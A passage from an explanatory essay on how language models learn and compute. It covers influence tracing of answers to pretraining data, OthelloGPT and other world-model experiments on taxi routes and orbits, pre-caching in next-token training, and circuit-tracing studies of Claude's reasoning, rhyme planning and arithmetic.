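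At first the network picked numbers from the program at random. Then it learned to favour values from the first few lines, which were right surprisingly often. It learned to follow the chains only after that, and then solved nearly all the programs. The final mechanism built on the early heuristic, so a network with a general method may still contain the shortcuts it learned on the way.

### Tracing answers to training documents

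Nobody can watch a commercial language model develop in this much detail. Millière and Buckner point out that people can often explain a surprising ability afterwards by looking at the training data. If the data contains thousands of chess games, a model's ability to produce plausible chess moves is not very mysterious. The main question is whether the model draws on text that contains the answer or on text that shows how to find it.

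In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer given by two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

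Ruis and colleagues estimated each document's influence from how it would have changed the model's weights during training. Measuring the influence directly would require retraining the model without that document and seeing how much less probable the answer became, which is infeasible for 5 million documents.

For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only two of the mathematical problems. For the larger model, they contained the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical problems. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but in documents with little influence.

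The documents that influenced answers to the mathematical problems mostly showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, they included code and textbook-style formulas for calculating a slope from any two points. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. Each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents.

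This is what we would expect if the models had learned a procedure and were applying it to new numbers. Similar wording might also explain it, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. With these questions, the documents' influence mostly didn't carry over from one question to the next, though some of the original effect seemed to come from how the solutions were laid out.

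The main weakness is the small sample of pretraining data, 5 million documents or about 2.5 billion tokens. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that did contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such easy arithmetic, and I agree, but it would be a more serious worry for harder problems. They also ignored post-training, though they used post-trained models to write the answers.

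A better check is to remove documents and retrain, which is feasible with small models. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models with up to 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying, such as starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The main model still solved all 200 test problems of this missing kind.

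The researchers went back to an early point in training and continued with one type of material missing:

| Removed from training | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random material | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Solutions written as code | 139 |
| Solutions described in words | 144 |

Without worked examples, the model didn't learn to solve the test problems. But these examples also used the same layout as the test, so removing them took away practice with the format as well as the method. The models could combine familiar operations in a new order, but they were accurate only within the range of numbers they had trained on.

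Lee and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with influence estimates. Their method predicted the effects of removing text very well over short stretches of training but hardly at all over a whole run. When they restarted training with a different seed, the rankings of individual passages changed completely, but the types of material that mattered most stayed the same. Ruis and colleagues used a different method, so this doesn't refute their results, but it suggests that their findings about kinds of documents are more reliable than any claim about a particular document.

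Researchers can trace internal mechanisms to training text in the same way. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more probable as the next word. Many researchers think these heads let models learn from examples in a prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

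The training passages that contributed most to these heads were highly repetitive, and many came from web markup and typesetting code. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed the formation of the heads, and repeating those passages sped it up. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt changed along with the heads. Removing or repeating random passages had almost no effect. So a general ability can come from text that looks useless and is unrelated to the tasks people later use that ability for.

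### New mathematics

The arithmetic in these studies is trivial by current standards. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

A model's test score could always partly reflect answers it saw in training, but a new theorem can't have been in its training data. In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose central idea came from an internal version of Claude without human input. The 3-SAT problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. Faster methods existed, but most experts believed that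 the time must always grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In the new algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

The model can't have stored this answer, because nobody had written it. Researchers widely used the opposite conclusion, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as a working assumption. A program that only predicted what people tend to write about 3-SAT would therefore have predicted text consistent with that hypothesis.

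Generating many attempts at a proof and keeping the one that passes a proof checker succeeds only if the model already favours steps that are likely to work. Luck is not enough, because even a single sentence has too many plausible versions to try them all, and a proof is far longer. How the model favours those steps remains an open question. It may have a large stock of heuristics about which techniques suit which problems, as human mathematicians do.

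### What pretraining and reinforcement learning contribute

These systems' abilities come from both next-token prediction on human text and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not anyone has ever written them down. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new methods or mainly makes them better at using what they learned in pretraining.

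Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the base models could already find the solutions, but only rarely. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100.

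*ProRL* (2025), from a team at NVIDIA, reports a different result after much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some types of problem that the base model failed on every attempt. Both studies used small models by current standards. I suspect that both effects are real and that the balance depends on how long and varied the training is.

Even if reinforcement learning only made existing skills more reliable, it could make a very large difference. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in 0.6% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in 37%. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to argue that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. But all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for proofs,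 because a single false step makes a proof invalid.

Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from later training. Lee and colleagues pretrained small models on either web text or code, with no arithmetic, and then gave both the same brief training in arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, compared with 26 for the one pretrained on web text. Code itself may not be the cause. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) disputes the common view that it is, and attributes the benefit to text with clearly structured reasoning, whether or not it is code.

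To separate the two contributions to the 3-SAT result, researchers would have to give Claude's base model many thousands of attempts at the same problem.

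## Models trained on games, street maps and orbits

Researchers struggle to check whether a large language model represents what a text is about, because nobody can write down all the facts behind an ordinary text. Checking is easier with board games, where the moves so far determine the position of every piece, so researchers can compare a model's internal activity with the true position at every turn. A taxi's position on a street map and a planet's position around a star are just as easy to check. Several teams have therefore trained small networks from scratch on records of games, routes and orbits, without giving them the rules, the map or the laws of motion.

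### OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, which can happen to the same disc many times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The token for C4 doesn't indicate who played there or that C4 is next to B4. The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

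In new games, OthelloGPT's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. A copy trained on about 112,000 championship games had a higher error rate of 5.17%.

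The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activity, always misclassified at least 20%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had trouble reading the colour of discs. OthelloGPT classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When they trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. This coding is simpler because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. But to identify black discs, a linear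 probe would have to detect discs that are "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a weighted sum can't express that either-or condition.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether OthelloGPT uses this internal board, Li and colleagues changed one square in it, for example from white to black. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they compared those with the network's ten most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the internal activity alone.

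They repeated this with 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors was even lower, at 0.06. This is the best evidence against the idea that OthelloGPT only associates lists of moves with likely continuations, because no list of legal moves leads to these positions. The network must have been applying something like the rules to the squares as it represented them. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a vector to each layer's activity. When they also removed a disc from the internal board, the predictions averaged only 0.02 errors.

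So OthelloGPT's board meets the conditions for a representation. Li and colleagues also measured which squares mattered for each predicted move. In the network trained on random games, these were nearly always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it was predicting experts' choices.

Chess models provide similar evidence. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) found an internal representation of the board in a model trained to predict the text of chess games, and could change the model's moves by editing that representation. The model also estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves but isn't part of the position.

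### How OthelloGPT works out the board

A person following a game would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as moves to do this. OthelloGPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it has to work out the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the network in 2024 found that it seems to do this with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just played D2, and D3 and D4 are both occupied, then D3 now belongs to that player. This is often right, but it fails if the opponent holds D4 and there is no disc beyond it to complete the trap. Other rules would then have to correct the mistake, and the researchers found that the layers often strengthen and weaken the same part of the internal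 board. They couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact method, but their best guess was that it has only a "bag of heuristics".

These heuristics are compatible with OthelloGPT having a world model, though people sometimes treat them as evidence against one. They explain how the network fills in the board, and the interventions show that it then uses the board to choose moves. With only eight layers, a collection of local rules may even be close to the best method available.

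The heuristics do make the internal board less reliable. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) take the Othello experiments as support for the view that language models can internalise the rules of a complex system. They describe a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. For Othello, this means that playing a move and then reading the internal board should give the same result as reading the board first and then applying the rules to it. Local rules that sometimes conflict can come close to this ideal but don't guarantee it. If mistakes were independent, an accuracy of 99.6% per square would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time.

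OthelloGPT also doesn't seem to rely on its internal board for everything. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onwards, where the network had worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. These became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

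### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model is tracking the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

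Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules of such a domain if it always allows exactly the legal next tokens. Being nearly perfect guarantees much less, because two different positions may allow the same next move, and the same move after that, and differ only much later. They therefore test longer continuations. If L(s) is the set of all sequences that can legally follow a history s, then

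L(s₁) = L(s₂) if both histories lead to the same state

L(s₁) ≠ L(s₂) if they lead to different states

A taxi driver who knows the city should see the same options at a corner no matter how the taxi got there, and different options at different corners. This is close to the requirement for a belief state.

They applied this test to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The routes were based on the recorded start and end points of real rides, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The transformers learned from sequences of directions such as "east" and "north", without seeing the map. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, and they usually found the shortest route between two points. Their internal activity also appeared to encode the taxi's location.

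But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it looked little like Manhattan. It had flyovers above other streets and streets that ran in physically impossible directions. The models also performed badly when they had to take detours.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a model trained on the shortest routes. It produced valid routes to new destinations 99.3% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection with 92.6% accuracy. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a legal turn that wasn't the model's first choice, the success rate fell to 69.2%. Some of these routes had no replaced turns, so the model must have failed on more than 31% of the routes that did.

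The model did even worse when Zhong and colleagues compared two routes that reached the same corner on the way to the same destination. They took continuations that the model generated after one route and checked whether they were also plausible after the other, meaning that the model gave them a probability above 1%. The model passed this test only 10.8% of the time.

The detour test is demanding because a model trained only on shortest routes has had little practice at recovering from a wrong turn, but that is exactly when a map is useful. The model seems to track roughly where the taxi is without having a consistent record of how the streets connect. A good probe result for location is therefore weak evidence that the model has the rest of the map.

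### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and the law also applied to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

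The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then examined its inductive bias, which is the kind of pattern a learner tends to find when it has only a few examples. A model that tracked the positions, velocities and masses in Newton's theory should easily learn any simple quantity based on them.

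The researchers trained 100 copies of the model, each on 100 examples of a different simple quantity of this kind. The copies didn't generalise as they should have. They often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The most striking test used the gravitational force itself:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

A small planet's mass can't be inferred from its orbit, so the researchers gave the model two true force values for every solar system it would be tested on. Within each system, only the distance r changes, so the model had to learn how force depends on distance. After training the model on thousands of other systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),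 which doesn't include distance. A simple comparison method with access to the true state produced Newton's law every time.

The search always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, that formula may just fit their errors, so we shouldn't conclude that the transformer was computing cosines of cosines. But if the model had been using one law of gravity, the formulas should have been much more alike.

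### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than any others, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. It only partly succeeded. The best linear fit from its token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and in the model's internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

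Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as it generated an orbit, sometimes sending the planet into the sun, so they added noise to the positions during training to make the model more robust. Its predictions became better than those of models that used tokens, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. That depended on how many positions the model could use:

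| Positions the model could use | Best R² for the force | Best R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough in principle because of how motion works. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms extend the path in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model that can use only two positions has to calculate that bend, which depends on the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse was also more accurate, because noise in any one position matters less.

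So the model with the longer context had internal knowledge about orbits. It represented their shapes, as Kepler did, but not the forces behind them. We would expect this if training favours only what helps to predict the training data. Liu and colleagues argue that real scientific understanding requires knowing the forces, because this would also allow predictions in situations unlike that data, though they describe their argument as speculation.

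Their evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't prove that the models use the forces or the ellipses. They also gave every sun the same mass, whereas the masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' simulations. The sun's mass can't be calculated from two positions, so a shorter context would not have been enough to recover Newton's law in those simulations.

### Knowledge the next token doesn't need

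Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello. They trained these models further to output the whole board, and found that when a model got the board wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The models seemed to group positions by their legal next moves and to ignore some differences that didn't affect those moves.

But the models had still learned something about these differences. The researchers trained a transformer to tell which colour had more discs on the board, a task that depends on every square. It was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it started from scratch.

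Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation for both findings. They call a square useless for the next prediction if flipping the disc on it wouldn't change which moves are legal. It seems odd that training on the next token would teach a model anything about such a square. To explain why it does, they trace the training signal, the information about errors that determines how each weight changes.

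There are three ways training can affect the contents of the vector that OthelloGPT computes in one of its layers after, say, the 20th move.

In direct learning, the vector helps to predict the 21st move. If that prediction is poor, training adjusts the weights to make the vector more useful for it. Direct learning doesn't train the model to record a disc that has no effect on the 21st move.

In pre-caching, the vector helps with later predictions. Attention can carry information from the 20th move to the 40th, so during training, an error in predicting the 41st move can change what the network computes at the 20th. This makes it useful to record a disc that doesn't matter yet but will later, and to track the ball's position in the earlier logs.

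Circuit sharing happens because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text. Suppose training produces weights that compute the colour of D4 because it matters at the 30th move of many games. Those weights also run at the 20th move, so the network will tend to compute the colour there too, even if nothing uses the result.

Rofin and colleagues prove that these three parts add up to the whole training signal:

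total signal = direct + pre-cached + shared

They then tested the idea on a simple task. Each text had ten random tokens, followed by ten tokens chosen from whichever had been most frequent so far. Tracking the most frequent token doesn't help predict the random half, but ordinary networks did it from the start. When the researchers blocked pre-caching and also used separate weights for the two halves, the networks represented the most frequent token much less reliably. In a harder task that needed two steps of attention, networks without pre-caching couldn't learn the solution.

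For Othello, they trained a network, then repeated the training exactly and measured how much each part of the signal pushed the internal board towards its final form. These are the 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units:

| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
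| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that were useless for the next move, direct learning had no clear effect, since its interval includes zero. Pre-caching had a clear effect, and circuit sharing had a larger one. The network therefore learned these squares too, but less robustly. Probes decoded them less accurately than useful squares in every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because the measurements come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

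This helps explain why the Othello model's internal board is fragile. Next-token training does teach a model about things that don't affect the next token, but it does so indirectly, and the model learns them with more gaps than if every prediction depended on them.

The researchers also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The models' average loss was 2.53 normally and 3.29 when the researchers blocked pre-caching. The geometric mean probability of the correct token was therefore about 8% with pre-caching and less than 4% without it. The models without pre-caching could still use information from earlier words, but training hadn't prepared the vectors for those words to be useful later.

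Probes identified parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well in both kinds of model. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that recorded how far through the original story a passage came. This fits the idea that a model can learn simple grammar from predicting the next word alone, while learning broader facts about a text depends more on training signals from further ahead in the text.

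### What makes a map appear

The taxi and Othello models learned incomplete maps, but some networks learn very clean ones. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines a particularly simple case, a random walk on a square grid that must end on a given square after 20 steps, with every valid route equally likely.

If the walker has four steps left to reach a target two squares to the right, there are 16 possible routes. Nine of them start with a step to the right, so the probability of going right is 9/16. The probability is the same if the target is four squares to the right and the walker has eight steps left. A model that only predicts the next step could therefore treat these two situations alike, even though the remaining routes are different.

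The transformers in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* represented the walker's state and predicted its next step in different layers. Immediately after the first attention step, linear probes could read the walker's position and the time, which together are enough to predict the rest of the walk. Later layers turned this information into probabilities for the next step. When the researchers added a second possible target or obstacles, the internal map after attention stayed almost the same, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1, and the networks differed mainly in the later layers.

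The walker's position on the grid is the sum of its steps, which attention can easily compute by averaging over them. Manhattan, by contrast, has thousands of street connections that a model has to learn one by one. This may be why a clean map appeared for the grid but not in the taxi models.

The type of network also affects how it organises what it has learned, even when networks predict equally well. Recurrent networks, the older kind with a running memory, predicted the walks just as accurately but didn't show the map as a separate stage. Vafa and colleagues found the opposite ranking on another simple task, in which a token moves left or right along a short line. There, transformers had a weaker inductive bias towards the true position than recurrent networks did.

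### Training on several tokens at once

If next-token training leaves out what matters later, an obvious remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens ahead. Zhong and colleagues tried this and found that it helps in one way but causes a new problem.

Training a model to predict several steps ahead has the benefit of making situations with the same future more alike inside the model, but it can also teach the model links that never occur. In a toy example with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E, a small network trained to predict one step ahead learned that A leads to C. When the researchers also trained it to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the link from A to D as well, though D never follows A. Both C and D lead to E, so learning that A eventually leads to E strengthened the links from A to both.

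Zhong and colleagues therefore added another training task. The model also has to predict its own internal state a few steps later, after it has read the tokens in between. That state depends on the route taken and not only on where it ends, so it discourages impossible shortcuts. The results for taxi routes were:

| Training | Valid routes | Valid routes with random detours | Continuations shared by routes to the same corner |
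|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 99.3% | 69.2% | 10.8% |
| Next 8 tokens | 99.5% | 71.6% | 11.4% |
| Next 8 tokens and future internal states | 99.8% | 73.3% | 14.3% |
| True map | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The improvements are small, and the best model is still very far from having the true map. Training the model to predict eight tokens also made it slightly worse at telling different situations apart. When a continuation was legal in only one of two situations, the next-token model distinguished them 21.0% of the time, and the eight-token model 18.2%. Predicting further ahead doesn't seem to be enough to make a model learn a consistent map.

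### From small models to large ones

OthelloGPT shows that a network trained only to predict tokens can develop internal states that stand for something other than tokens. It could also apply its knowledge to positions that can't occur in a game. But excellent predictions don't guarantee a correct model of the domain, as the taxi and orbit models show.

It is harder to say which of these small models a large language model resembles on a given subject. OthelloGPT trained on 20 million games with the same few rules, whereas a language model's training text covers many subjects thinly, which should make consistent world models harder to learn. But that text can also include the rules of Othello, descriptions of Manhattan and textbooks on gravity, none of which the small models had. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method remains largely untested on open-ended language, where there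 is often no fixed map to compare with the model.

Rofin and colleagues studied some of these mechanisms in a larger model, Gemma 2, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights. Retraining it was impractical, so they removed one internal feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features related to code and other formal structure were unusually common both among those that mostly affected the next token and among those that mostly affected later ones. When the researchers strengthened features that mostly affected later tokens, the model wrote more code and punctuation. This suggests that pre-caching matters for formal material, where an opening bracket may affect what comes much later. But the researchers tested only the finished model, so their results can't establish how the features arose in training.

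Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of their force test to three leading models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers they were predicting were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models had been trained on a great deal of text about physics.

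This is weak evidence that they lacked a model of gravity. They may not have recognised what the numbers were, or may have failed to carry out hundreds of calculations. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now old. But it does distinguish being able to state Newton's law from using it on an unlabelled column of numbers. The small orbit model couldn't have learned the law in words, so its results don't show how often large models can state the law but not use it.

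## How large language models compute their answers

Ordinary text has nothing like the Othello board to check a model's internal activity against, so researchers study one prompt at a time. They look for the internal steps that lead to the answer, then change those steps to see whether the answer changes. The most detailed work of this kind comes from Anthropic, whose *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

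### Circuit tracing

The individual units of a large network are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces a method that trains a second network to imitate the step in each layer that transforms every vector separately. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at once, so each is more likely to stand for something a person can name. One feature might respond to Texas, and another might become active just before the name of a capital city.

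For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the score of the next token. They drop the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the routes from the prompt to the answer.

The graph describes the imitation, which doesn't match the original model exactly. It also treats the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published cases from those successes. The cases are good evidence that Claude can work in a certain way, but they don't show how often it does.

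Other researchers have since adapted the method to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and to models that process pictures as well as text, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Or it might have learned that "Austin" tends to follow text containing both "Dallas" and "capital".

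The graph contained both routes from Dallas to Austin. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together raised the score of "Austin". In the shorter one, Dallas connected directly to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues first weakened the Dallas features. This also weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When the researchers instead weakened the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

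The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Claude answered "Sacramento". A stored link between the words "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain this. Claude was using an internal representation of Texas, and replacing it with one of California produced the answer that would be right if Dallas were in California.

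The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes when the model runs normally. Some swaps also needed unusually strong changes, particularly those that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state.

A similar experiment tested whether such states depend on particular words. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Claude used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, and separate features for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time, though the new features had to be activated at six times their normal strength. Still, if Claude had learned only which strings follow which, features from an English prompt could not have changed its Chinese answer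 like this.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write most of that line without a particular ending planned and to look for a rhyme only at the last word.

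Suppressing the "rabbit" features led Claude to write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Injecting "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems led Claude to end the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, changing the features at any token other than the line break had no effect. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison.

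So Claude's choice of the next token can depend on a word it won't write until several tokens later. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The imitation network may not have captured them in the rest, or Claude may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if an internal state representing a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it to fit. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" internally, but it isn't planning if it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

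The simplest test in one study of Alibaba's Qwen3 models used the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". Versions with fewer than 2 billion weights always chose "a", while the version with 14 billion chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five often corrected models that had failed.

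Qwen3 planned much less in couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of verse directed attention back to the end of the first line, which supplied the sound to match. When Hanna and Ameisen changed that sound, the largest model they steered used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words it wrote before the rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did.

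Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the internal activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme:

| Model | Could a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Did replacing the activity there change the rhyme? |
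|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | yes, in up to 63% of lines |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | almost never |

Qwen3 and Llama 3 relied on the last word of the first line throughout. A probe could detect the information at the line break, but the models hardly used it. Size alone can't explain why they differed from the Gemma model, because the Llama model is more than twice as large.

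Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. When a rhyming word was injected at the line break, the model wrote it as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end, which the injection was meant to change, stayed the same. Jacopin considers this a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation, because the study used far smaller models than Claude and a different method of finding features.

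Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line as the first stage of planning, and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Remembering which sound to match is much easier than choosing a word and building a line towards it. The evidence that models can choose a word and build towards it is good for Claude 3.5 Haiku and weak for most of the open models.

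### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two main routes. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The heuristic adder described earlier worked in much the same way.

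The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the minute at which an observation ended. In a list of references, it helped predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

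This is better evidence of internal knowledge than the right answer to 36 + 59, which a model could have stored. The reference contained no plus sign and didn't give the journal's founding year. Claude had to connect the journal with that year and use the same piece of arithmetic to add the volume number to it.

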